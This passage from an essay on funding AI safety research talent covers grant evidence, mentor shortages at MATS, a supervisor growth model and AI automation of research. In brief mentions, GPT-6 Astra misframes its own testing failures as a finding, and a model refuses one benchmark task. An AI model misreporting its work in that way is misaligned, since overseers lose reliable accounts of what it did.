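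A charity that funds doctorates should therefore ask which of these policies its funding resembles. Akcigit and colleagues find that financial help has no effect where everyone can already afford to study. American departments that guarantee their students a stipend are close to that situation, although a computer scientist still gives up several years of an industry salary to do a doctorate. Sponsoring additional places in such a department is closer to the weakest policy in the table, unless the department is turning away many excellent applicants.

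### What grants do for scientists at different career stages

National policies cover very different recipients, so studies of individual grants are closer to the choice a funder faces. Some of the most convincing studies compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, because the two groups differ little except in luck. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren did this for large research grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. According to Bloom and colleagues' summary, a grant led to about one additional publication over five years. That was a 7% increase, so the typical winner would have published about 14 papers without the grant.

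The effect is probably so small because scientists who just missed out often found other money. The gain was larger for those who depended more on NIH. The 7% therefore measures the grant's effect on its recipient, and may understate its effect on science. When a rejected applicant gets support elsewhere, the other funder has less to give someone else, and the comparison leaves out the research that person could not do.

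Jacob and Lefgren also studied NIH's postdoctoral fellowships, using applications from 1980 to 2000. Like a large grant, a fellowship led to about one additional publication over five years, but from a much lower base, so the increase was about 20%. Because a fellowship costs far less than a large research grant, it produced more additional publications per dollar. The gain also came within the same five years, which might surprise a funder who sees early-career money as a bet on the distant future. But postdocs already have a doctorate, so the result may not apply to beginners. We also can't learn much from either estimate about the strongest applicants, because they were never near the cutoff.

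The terms of a grant can matter as well as its size. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared scientists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on NIH grants. The institute, a charity, gives leading biologists long, renewable appointments, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. NIH reviewed its grantees more often and expected them to deliver what they had proposed. The economists weighted the comparison group to resemble the institute's scientists and measured how each group's output changed after the appointments. The appointments raised the number of publications by 39% and roughly doubled the number among the most cited 1%.

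Those gains are much larger than the 7% from a standard grant, but the evidence for them is weaker. The institute picks scientists it expects to do well, and it may see promise that their publication records don't show. It also gives them generous budgets, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of freedom from the effect of money. Even so, a funder that believes it can identify exceptional people has some reason to support them for several years with few conditions. If it expects transformative AI within two or three years, it has less use for a scheme whose main advantage is that it tolerates early failure.

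Early funding sometimes attracts more funding. Bloom and colleagues describe a study by Sabrina Howell of the US government's small-business research programme, in which companies that narrowly won an early-stage grant were about twice as likely to later raise venture capital as those that narrowly missed one. A first grant might similarly convince other donors to support a new safety organisation, though donors, unlike venture investors, aren't looking for profit.

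Research grants also train the people who do the research. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, argue that a funder choosing between equally competent scientists should therefore prefer the younger one, who has more years left to use what the project teaches. This advantage is large if transformative AI makes human research redundant in 30 years, but it disappears if that happens in five, because a 30-year-old and a 55-year-old would have the same five years to apply what they learned.

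### Pay and new donations in AI safety

AI companies, not donors, largely determine how much it costs to hire an established safety researcher. Of the advertised salaries quoted earlier, Anthropic's lowest is nearly twice FAR.AI's highest. A non-profit can pay less than the companies do as long as it finds people who care enough about its mission or independence to accept a lower salary. Once it runs out of them, the next hire can be extremely expensive.

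Suppose a non-profit employs ten researchers at $190,000 each, and the eleventh will not come for less than $350,000. If it can pay only the newcomer the higher salary, the extra year of research costs $350,000. If it has to raise the other ten to the same level, the cost is $1.95 million. The other ten may deserve the raises, and some might leave without them, but the raises don't add to the research the ten already do.

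The benefit also depends on where the eleventh researcher comes from. Hiring from another safety non-profit moves work within the field, and hiring from a company's safety team may do the same. The field gains most when the person was working outside AI safety. A grant application that names the new staff but not their present jobs omits much of what a funder needs to estimate the grant's counterfactual effect.

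Romer's doubts about equipment apply less to AI research, which can require a great deal of computing, than to the work of university scientists in the 1990s, who spent little on equipment. At MATS, a fellow's computing allowance can be two and a half times the stipend. A safety funder buys too little computing to affect its price much, so spending on it can raise output without bidding up anyone's pay. R&D subsidies work fastest in the Danish model for the same reason. Money for computing is of little use to researchers who already have all they need, or whose work is mainly conceptual.

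New donations could soon test how quickly the field can grow. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). Some of its earlier shareholders may now have much more to give away, though any donations from the sale are still to come. Coefficient Giving's recruiters had already predicted a surge in giving. If the money for salaries quadrupled, the field would get 2.8 times as much research labour at an elasticity of 3, and pay would rise by 41%. At an elasticity of 0.25, it would get only 32% more labour, and pay would triple.

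American medical research had a milder version of this shock when Congress doubled the NIH budget between 1998 and 2003. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that no dramatic increase in high-quality research seemed to follow, and that the doubling worsened some existing problems, especially for younger researchers. The trouble began as soon as the growth stopped. According to a summary by SSTI, an American organisation that follows innovation policy, Freeman and Van Reenen concluded that rapid funding increases achieve substantially less than steady ones.

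Steady growth is harder to recommend to a funder with a deadline. Suppose the elasticity is 0.25 now and would be 3 in five years, once more people have trained and more organisations can manage them. A dollar spent on salaries today buys 20 cents' worth of additional labour. Held for five years, it would buy 75 cents' worth, but only if transformative AI has not arrived. With even odds on the fast and slow paths, there is a 43% chance that it has not, so the expected value of waiting is 32 cents, which is still better than spending now. With an 80% chance of the fast path, the expected value falls to 17 cents and spending now is slightly better. The case for spending now would be stronger if early research were worth more than late research, or if today's spending helped to create the later supply.

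We can't infer the elasticity in AI safety from the economics of science. Nobody has measured it, and it probably differs between, say, software engineers and people who can lead a research agenda. Fear of the technology could also bring in researchers without any rise in pay, an effect that studies of petroleum engineers would not capture. Useful output is also harder to measure in AI safety. A paper or patent is at least a rough sign of useful medical or industrial research, but a safety team could double its publications without making any AI system safer.

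### Paying established scientists to change fields

A grant to change fields avoids part of the pay problem, because the funder pays only the newcomer and does not have to raise anyone else's salary. Coefficient Giving's transition funding works this way. But the newcomer produces less while learning the subject.

On the earlier assumptions, a scientist from another field who is paid $200,000 a year for five years does 4.25 years' worth of research, which costs about $235,000 per year of research. Raising pay across the whole field would be cheaper only if the elasticity were above 5.7. If transformative AI arrives in just two years, the same scientist does 1.25 years' worth at $320,000 per year of research, and the threshold falls to 1.7. Recruiting from other fields therefore compares well with a general pay rise even on a short timeline, provided suitable people exist and adapt well to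 the work.

Jewish scientists who moved to the United States after the Nazi regime drove them out of Germany in the 1930s boosted American innovation in chemistry. Most of the effect came from new people entering the émigrés' fields, according to work cited by Bloom and colleagues. An established researcher who joins a field may therefore add more than their own output. But the émigrés stayed in subjects where they were already experts, whereas a physicist who moves into AI safety starts with research skills but without expertise in the subject.

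After the Soviet Union collapsed and many of its mathematicians emigrated, American mathematicians published less, perhaps because journals and university departments had only so much room. AI safety could have a similar problem if money brings in experienced scientists faster than organisations can create posts and research agendas for them. A professor who brings a laboratory, a university post and several students would strain the field less than one who needs the field to provide them.

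A funder can reduce the risk by paying for a short trial. Three months is long enough for an experienced scientist to attempt a small project with a safety team and for both sides to judge the fit. At $200,000 a year, the trial costs $50,000 in salary, less than half the cost of one year of a doctorate at MIT. If one trial in three leads to a lasting move, the funder spends $150,000 on trials for each scientist who stays. Spread over five years of work, that adds $30,000 a year, far less than the cost of bidding for the same few people when the elasticity is low.

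## Why trainees and supervisors depend on each other

Even an experienced scientist on a three-month trial needs someone on the safety team to judge their work, and a beginner needs much more supervision. Training therefore takes time from the same established researchers whom a funder might otherwise pay to do research. Trainees partly make up for this by running experiments that their supervisors would never get to. Training new researchers and funding established ones are partly complements, meaning that more of one raises the value of the other. Extra fellowships achieve little if nobody is free to supervise the fellows, and a researcher with more ideas than time achieves less without people to test them.

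A grant to a professor often pays for both research and training, because the professor can use it to hire a doctoral student as a research assistant. A charity that gives the student a fellowship pays for the same training. With a grant, though, the professor chooses the student and the topic, so a funder who picks a professor working on safety can be fairly sure that the student will work on it too. A student with a personal fellowship can more easily leave a bad supervisor or leave safety research.

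Fellowship programmes do the reverse. MATS covers its fellows' stipends and computing, so a mentor who takes two fellows gets twelve weeks of help from both at no charge. Part of the training grant therefore in effect subsidises established researchers. A funder that labels its grants "training" or "research" according to who receives the money will misjudge how much of each it is funding.

### What supervision costs the supervisor

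According to MATS, each fellow at the Alignment Research Center, one of the groups offering places in the summer 2026 programme, meets a mentor for at least an hour a week, and two or three hours is not unusual. In 2023 MATS estimated that mentors could typically spare one or two hours. This time comes out of research. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues asked the 20 or so mentors in the winter 2023–24 programme what they would have given up to take on one more fellow, and 95% said the time would have come from their own projects.

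Whether a supervisor loses overall depends on how good the trainee is compared with the supervisor. If a mentor gives three hours a week to a fellow who works 40, the mentor breaks even when an hour of the fellow's work is worth 7.5% of an hour of the mentor's. In the CAIS models, a student's hour counts for a tenth of a scientist's, so a scientist who mentors a student gains four scientist hours for three lost. A professor's hour counts for ten scientist hours, so a professor gives up 30 to gain the same four. The weights are guesses, and the three hours leave out time spent choosing fellows and reading drafts. Still, on these figures, the people best able to teach may lose the most by teaching, at least until their trainees improve.

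Mentors gave mixed accounts of how they benefited. Far fewer found that the programme advanced their own research agenda than had hoped it would, which Rocket and colleagues attribute mainly to first-time mentors expecting too much of ten weeks. One said that a project on benchmarking interpretability methods was getting done only because of the programme. Another thought the research mattered less than the mentoring practice, which meant they could take on more people three to six months sooner. On average, mentors judged that they had become 18% better at mentoring, so a programme for beginners also trains some supervisors.

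MATS also employs research managers, who support fellows alongside their mentors. Fellows estimated that these managers gave them about 1,200 extra productive hours in total over the ten weeks. Mentors estimated their own total gain at about 130 hours, with a median of four. By these estimates, research managers help trainees a lot but free up little of a mentor's time, perhaps because they cannot take over the technical discussions. Of the mentors who had a research manager, 40% thought it would help if the manager had more research experience. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists research managers among the hardest people to find, although it argues that a good one need not be a great researcher.

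### How much a good supervisor matters

Students of eminent scientists tend to do well, but eminent scientists also attract the best students. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) separated these two explanations by studying a change in faculty that no student had chosen. In 1933 and 1934, the Nazi government dismissed 41 of the 224 mathematics professors at German universities, most because they were Jewish and others because of their politics. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 and Berlin lost 5 of its 13, while Munich and Hamburg lost none. The 41 had produced nearly half of the 224 professors' recent work, measured by citations.

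Waldinger followed the 690 people who earned mathematics doctorates in Germany between 1923 and 1938 and estimated how their careers varied with the average citation record of their department's professors. The table gives the effect of a rise in that average of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely departments differed.

| Outcome | All students | Effect of better professors |
|---|---|---|
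| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 points |
| Had any citations in their lifetime | 30% | +16 points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11 | +6.3 |

Each effect is slightly more than half of the average, which is very large for a difference in surroundings. A funder could plausibly gain more by placing the same student in a much stronger department than by shortening the training by a year. The study measures the whole department, however, not the student's own supervisor. Times Higher Education reported that the dismissals did most harm to students whose supervisors had been highly cited, which suggests that the supervisor accounts for much of the effect. But those students' work was also interrupted, because most of the dismissed professors emigrated at once.

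The same dismissals affected other professors differently. *Peer Effects in Science*, a companion study, found that the quality of the local department made no difference to their output, though the quality of their co-authors did. Established scientists have a network outside their department, which most students lack. If an AI company or a non-profit hires a leading safety researcher away from a university, the colleagues left behind may carry on much as before while the students lose a great deal. A funder paying for such a move should subtract the students' loss when estimating the grant's counterfactual effect.

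Supervisors with many trainees have less time for each. In *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022) used records of 309,654 careers to link scientists in chemistry, physics and neuroscience to the people who trained them. They tracked who went on to supervise at least one person within 25 years, a measure closely relevant to a growing field. In the 1990s, people from the largest quarter of research groups were 30–40% less likely to do so than people from the smallest quarter. Those from large groups who did become supervisors had more trainees and more citations than those from small groups.

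One explanation is that trainees compete for the supervisor's attention. Large groups may also attract more people who never meant to stay in universities, and the study counts someone who leads a team at a company as a dropout if the records list no trainees for them. Xing and colleagues matched similar scientists to reduce such differences, but differences missing from the records could remain. Their result is still a reason not to assume that a supervisor who takes twice as many trainees will produce twice as many supervisors.

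### Whether AI safety is short of supervisors

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, aiming for a mix of AI companies, non-profits, safety businesses, think tanks, government bodies and funders. Teichman concluded that technical organisations cannot absorb the talented juniors now arriving, because each senior researcher can guide only a few before quality suffers, and money doesn't remove that limit. Organisations therefore become extremely selective and hire the field's scarcest people, those who can set their own direction and need hardly any supervision.

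The shortage also affects how employers choose candidates. Employers that cannot risk a bad hire want to hear from a trusted colleague who has worked with the candidate, which they find more informative than degrees, interviews or even publications. This makes supervisors the field's main source of references as well as its teachers. Some interviewees wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow's judgement, speed and independence that many employers could use. Several also said that three months is too short to tell whether a researcher can work independently or does well only under close guidance.

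Teichman describes the work as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and does not say how many of the 23 reported the problem. Few of the interviews concerned governance. MATS also has an interest in the answer, since it supplies both fellows and references. Some larger organisations did have the capacity to supervise more people but could not get permission to hire them.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the April 2026 review, reaches the same conclusion, but it relies heavily on MATS for its information and cites Teichman's interviews, so it adds less support than a separate inquiry would. The 2,000 to 2,500 fellows it expects to finish in 2026 far outnumber the thousand or so people who worked in the field full time the year before, even if some fellows complete two programmes. The fellowships need surprisingly little supervision, and the constraint comes afterwards,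 when fellows need someone to hire them. At two hours a week for twelve weeks, supervising 2,250 fellows would take about 27 years of full-time work. Supervising them all as employees for a year, with the same weekly meetings, would take more than 110.

Few of the AI safety jobs on offer are meant for new researchers. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight organisations on 17 June. Four (6%) were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had explicitly senior titles. A role counted as open to beginners if its title contained a word such as "intern" or "junior", or if it asked for two years' experience or less. Only 11 roles listed a minimum amount of experience, and the median was four years.

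The sample is too small to support strong conclusions, since two more junior openings would have raised their share from 6% to over 8%. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Coverage roster* (2026) lists 51 of the 69 roles at three employers, Goodfire, CAIS and Apollo Research, and none at Redwood Research or the Centre for the Governance of AI, whose vacancies the project could not collect automatically. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Method & limitations* (2026) also classes every "manager" and "lead" as senior, so the 46% counted as senior includes chiefs of staff and others who will never supervise research. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) likewise found few entry-level roles on its own job board, but it found few senior ones too. Employers told its staff that they would love to hire people with decades of experience, and often don't advertise such posts. Neither source shows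 how many supervisors the field lacks.

However, the 87 people who applied to mentor at MATS for winter 2024–25 asked for 223 fellows in total, when the programme had room for 80. The next summer, 115 people applied. By winter 2026, MATS was accepting only 27% of would-be mentors, down from 100% in summer 2022, according to someone defending MATS in the discussion thread *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. This astonished one reader, who had assumed that senior researchers had no time to spare.

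Not everyone who is willing to mentor is good at it. Twelve advisers rated the people who applied to be mentors, and MATS accepted those who averaged at least seven out of ten, plus some rated between five and seven. But it set those thresholds partly to fit the number of places, so it probably turned away some capable mentors. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 189 trainee applicants as people they might take, and 63 of those went onto the waiting list (MATS, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2026). Mentoring a free assistant for twelve weeks, with help from support staff, is also much easier than employing a junior for years. The field could therefore have plenty of people who will supervise briefly at someone else's expense, but too few who can do it as part of a permanent job.

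### A simple model of growth

When a reader objected that an assessment of AI Safety Camp had ignored how research leads limit the field's size, Holton replied that including them would require a model of how students and mentors interact. Even a crude model shows how much depends on speed. Suppose that 100 supervisors each take two trainees, that half of the trainees stay and become supervisors themselves, and that this takes eight years. The 200 trainees yield 100 new supervisors, so the number doubles in year eight. In general, if N supervisors each take k trainees and a share p of them become supervisors, then after n rounds of training the number is:

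N × (1 + kp)ⁿ

The assumption of two trainees per supervisor roughly matches MATS in winter 2024–25, when it placed 77 fellows with 38 mentors, though by summer 2026 the ratio was closer to one fellow per mentor. The table shows the eight-year path, a three-year path, and what happens if a funder also pays 50 established researchers to start supervising immediately. The model assumes that nobody retires or leaves, and that each supervisor takes two new trainees when the previous two finish.

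| Path to becoming a supervisor | Supervisors at the start | Year 3 | Year 6 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight years | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Three years | 100 | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Eight years, plus 50 established people | 150 | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Three years, plus 50 established people | 150 | 300 | 600 | 600 |
| Eight years, only 19% become supervisors | 100 | 100 | 100 | 138 |
| Three years, only 19% become supervisors | 100 | 138 | 190 | 190 |

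If transformative AI arrives in year six, the three-year path will have quadrupled the number of supervisors, while the eight-year path will have added none. On the eight-year path, the original 100 supervisors will have given up about 90 years of their own work, at three hours a week for each trainee. The only gain will be 1,200 years of research by trainees, which makes up for the lost work if each of those years is worth more than 7.5% of a supervisor's year.

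If a funder gives even odds to the fast and slow paths described earlier, there is a 34% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time the first new supervisors are ready if that takes eight years, and a 54% chance if it takes three. If the funder gives the fast path an 80% chance, these figures fall to 15% and 35%. Producing supervisors sooner is therefore worth most to funders who expect AI soonest.

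Some people are ready to supervise within three years. Neel Nanda was training newcomers for MATS within three years of finishing his bachelor's degree, and Marius Hobbhahn was advising it on which mentors to accept within two years of joining as a trainee. Neither is typical, and the assumption that half of all trainees will ever supervise is generous. Mentors assessed 56 fellows in winter 2023–24 and thought 77% could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year, but only 16% could found a new safety organisation. In Waldinger's data, 19% of doctoral graduates became full professors. If the same share of trainees became supervisors, the number of supervisors would less than double by year six, even if each trainee needed only three years.

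Giving each supervisor more trainees may not produce more new supervisors, because crowding could lower each trainee's chance of becoming one. Suppose two trainees produce one new supervisor on average. If adding a third cuts each trainee's chance by 35%, in line with the gap that Xing and colleagues found between large and small groups, the three produce 0.98. That gap came from comparing whole research groups, so it is only a rough guide to the effect of adding one trainee.

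Paying established researchers to supervise works immediately, without waiting for trainees to mature. Two trainees at three hours a week each take up 15% of a researcher's time, worth $30,000 a year at the $200,000 used earlier. Fifty researchers would cost $1.5 million a year, before the trainees' stipends. By comparison, producing one supervisor through five-year doctorates costs $1.2 million if half of the students succeed, and over $3 million if 19% do. Because the payment buys hours from people already in the field, it does not drive up pay through competition for new researchers. It takes 7.5 years of experienced research from the field annually, and it will fail if those who accept the money are poor teachers. The applicants MATS turned away are an obvious place to look, starting with those whose ratings narrowly missed the cutoff.

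### Fewer beginners, or more people who can supervise

One response to the shortage is to train fewer juniors until the field can employ them. Thousands of fellows are competing for a few entry-level posts, and each additional fellow has a smaller chance of a job than the last. But cutting places would free little senior time. If the estimate of 27 working years is roughly right, ending every fellowship in 2026 would return less than 3% of the field's labour to research, though some of the most experienced.

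Cuts to training would also leave fewer people who could become supervisors. Kidd, of MATS, argues that training a researcher takes a long time and often requires an apprenticeship with scarce mentors, and that many people who start don't become researchers. Kidd also says that many applicants MATS rejects are already very proficient. If so, a funder can be more selective and still find enough good candidates, but it cannot easily predict which of them will lead others.

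The alternative is to train more people to supervise, and the kind of training matters as much as the number of places. In the thread on MATS's standards, one critic complained that the typical fellow had become weaker over several cohorts, and that many could no longer explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. The MATS defender denied this and pointed to rising scores on coding tests, better mentor ratings and better job placements. They were partly talking about different abilities. The defender agreed that most mentors now want people who are good at running experiments, and the critic replied that large employers pay for this skill even if the field needs leaders more. Teichman also found that employers mostly ask for people who can carry out an existing agenda, but suggested that people who can set a new one may be worth more to the field.

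A programme that meets employers' present demand may therefore do little to increase the supply of supervisors, even if it trains many people. The April review favours new programmes that recruit more senior people or fill particular gaps in hiring. *AI safety undervalues founders* makes a related case for people who start organisations where others can work, though its author runs a safety organisation and admits the conflict of interest. Unlike another round of short fellowships, both proposals would increase the number of juniors the field can absorb.

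The evidence favours keeping the number of beginners' places roughly steady and spending additional money on the stage that follows. A twelve-month extension at MATS's rate costs about $92,000, as much as five new fellows' stipends, and gives an employer time to see whether someone can work alone. A funder could reserve these extensions for fellows who show judgement about what to work on, and ask each to supervise a newcomer in the second half of the year. Nobody has measured how many would become good supervisors as a result. MATS could begin to find out by recording how many of its alumni now supervise others and how long they took to start.

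## How AI that does research changes the value of training

Supervisors take on trainees partly to run experiments they don't have time to run themselves, and AI can now do some of that work. Once AI can do a task as well as a trainee for less money, the trainee's skill at that task loses most of its value, even if transformative AI is still years away.

### The useful window

A skill's useful window runs from when someone finishes learning it until AI automates it or transformative AI arrives, whichever comes first. Someone who finishes training after AI has automated the skill has no useful window.

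Suppose that AI takes over running experiments in three years and choosing research directions in eight, and that transformative AI arrives in ten. An established researcher can already do both. A fellow needs one year to learn to run experiments and four to learn to choose directions. A doctoral student needs two years for the first and seven for the second, including the wait for the programme to start.

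| Person | Running experiments: years before transformative AI | Running experiments: useful window | Choosing directions: years before transformative AI | Choosing directions: useful window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established researcher | 10 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Fellow | 9 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Doctoral student | 8 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

A fellow who never moves beyond running experiments has two useful years instead of nine. If a $60,000 fellowship creates the whole career, each useful year costs about $30,000 in training instead of $6,700. That is still cheap if another employer pays the salary. A fellowship that only brings someone into the field six months early still adds six months of work, as long as they fall inside the window. Automation therefore most reduces estimates that credit training with decades of later work.

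When AI runs the experiments, good ideas also become more valuable, because whoever chooses the directions can test more of them. Suppose this doubles the value of a year spent choosing directions. The established researcher then has three ordinary years and five doubled ones, worth 13 ordinary years. The fellow's four years all fall in the doubled period and are worth eight, which is 62% of the established researcher's total, up from 50% without the doubling. The doctoral student gets one doubled year, or 15%. Automating experiments can therefore strengthen the case for training people to choose directions, provided they learn quickly.

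Nobody knows these dates, so S(t) in the survival formula becomes the chance that neither event has happened by year t. Suppose transformative AI arrives at a constant rate of 0.1 a year and AI automates running experiments at an independent rate of 0.3, for a combined rate of 0.4. Someone who needs a year of training then has 67% as much useful time with that skill as an established researcher, and someone who needs five years has 14%. If only transformative AI mattered, the figures would be 90% and 61%. For choosing research directions, with an automation rate of 0.05, they are 86% and 47%. Faster AI progress would bring all the dates forward together, so adding the rates somewhat underestimates the useful years.

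### What AI can do when a score shows progress

Junior researchers mostly carry out experiments that someone else has chosen, and AI is strongest at this kind of work. METR measures this ability by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

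At that pace the horizon grows tenfold each year. It would reach nearly seven working weeks by late 2027 and more than a year of full-time work by late 2028. A fellow who starts in January 2027 and takes two years to reach full output would then be competing with AI that can complete half of the software projects that take a person more than a year.

The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, but that equals only about four months of progress at the current pace. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much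 easier for models than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks. Above half an hour, difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length, which supports using the measure for long tasks.

A bigger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares task lengths estimated from METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their models complete 80% of the time in the companies' own work. The estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If real work followed the same trend, this gap would delay automation by about a year and a half. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly than the estimates between June and October, so the delay may be lengthening. The delay could give next year's fellows several good years before their work is automated, when otherwise automation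 might arrive before they are fully productive.

The most direct evidence on AI safety comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had five at a time work on one failure, such as deception or sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), in a small open model. Each automated researcher read earlier work, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, checked the model's scores on several benchmarks and tried again, for up to 48 hours. On all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen.

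For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing an idea. The AI's best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the people chose, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the AI, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI's score was the best of about 150 attempts. In a second experiment, which is stronger evidence of the AI's ability, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the AI choose its own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, though people had still decided which failures mattered and how to score them.

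AI is also improving quickly at designing experiments, which takes more skill than running them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested design separately by having a model or a human expert describe each experiment in words while the same AI coder ran it. To reach the same result, the experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about 30 times as much. The model refused one of the benchmark's eight tasks. On each of the other seven, it was compared with the best of at least two experts, from a group of 24 who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. However, the problem was fixed in advance and feedback came quickly. Efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, but the quality of the final result has doubled only about every 15 months.

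In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, under human supervision. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and doesn't show whether Claude took over junior or senior tasks. Outsiders also cannot easily check how much AI speeds up the company's work. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help competitors.

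### What AI can do when the work needs judgement

Senior researchers decide which problems deserve attention, and AI models get much weaker results on tests of that skill. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

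In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety projects. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. Wang (2026) reran the test in November and found two newer models near chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*). With so few pairs, luck can easily move a score by five points, so the newer models may be no worse than the old ones. But they show no sign of the rapid progress that METR found in coding. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that TASTE measures agreement with experts' preferences. It doesn't show which proposals would have worked, so a model that disagreed with the experts might sometimes be right.

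Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work and graded them by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met that standard on any task in November. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, a more clearly defined job.

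Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that, in a pilot experiment from the October round, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then mistakenly presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Models in that round could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments, which seems to contradict TasteVal. The results probably differ because TasteVal's models had a fixed goal and a score after every attempt, so they could learn from a bad design. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also answers no, based on early results from another Epoch test.

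Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Automation will probably reach most junior researchers one task at a time, so a job that consists of several such tasks will shrink before it disappears.

### Whether beginners can catch up with AI

Employers that MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, or between late 2027 and late 2030. On the output profile used earlier, a fellow who starts in January 2027 would finish less than a fifth of a year's work by late 2027 and 2.75 years' work by late 2030. A doctoral student would finish nothing by late 2027 and 0.75 years' work by late 2030. METR's time horizon has grown about tenfold since the interviews, which makes the later dates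 less likely than they seemed then.

Most of the technical organisations also expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. When a reader asked how well the findings of MATS's similar 2024 report had held up, the reply was that MATS had not formally checked, but that AI companies still wanted people who run experiments quickly, while admitting that AI will largely replace those skills in a few years. A company can sensibly hire someone for a skill that will be useful for only two more years, but a funder has less reason to support that person if it must also pay for their training.

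According to the interviewees, senior engineers also get far more out of AI tools. They notice when AI has designed code badly and explain how to fix it, whereas juniors often accept the output and build tangled programs that somebody has to rewrite. If AI doubles an experienced researcher's output and does nothing for a beginner's, the value of a year of the beginner's work halves relative to a year of the experienced researcher's. But the interviewees were mostly describing engineering, and many were senior people comparing themselves with their juniors.

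A randomised trial could settle whether new or established researchers gain more from AI, and METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) shows how one might work. In this pilot, METR randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A funder could pay for a similar trial comparing new fellows with their mentors, each working with and without AI.

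One reader of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* was more pessimistic than the employers. The reader expected AI to outperform top experts by 2028, and guessed that perhaps half of the people who start studying or working on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with leading AI systems at research. The reader would already put less effort into the earliest stages of recruitment.

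No data support the figure of half, and it could be wrong in either direction. If AI takes over running experiments before these entrants are fully productive, only those who learn to choose directions will remain useful as researchers. Mentors at MATS thought 16% of their fellows could found a safety organisation, and 19% of the German mathematics graduates in Waldinger's study became full professors. If a similar share of entrants learn to choose directions, far more than half would fall behind. But if AI's ability to do real research lags its performance on METR's tasks by 18 months or more, most people on the fast routes would do some useful work, even if AI overtook them later.

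One reply to the reader was that AI also shortens training, because new people use the models to teach themselves and don't need five years of research before they can contribute. Each year saved in training offsets automation coming a year earlier. If the fellow in the example could learn to choose directions in two years instead of four, the window would grow from four years to six.

This could plausibly happen through faster feedback. Gleave's case for doctorates rests on feedback being slow, since testing one idea can take six months. Where AI can run a test in an afternoon, a student could see the results of several ideas a week. The student would quickly learn which ideas raise a score, but not which scores matter, which Gleave thinks doctorates already teach badly. METR's figure of 1.8 also measures faster work, and people can work faster without learning anything, as the juniors who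 accept whatever AI produces may be doing.
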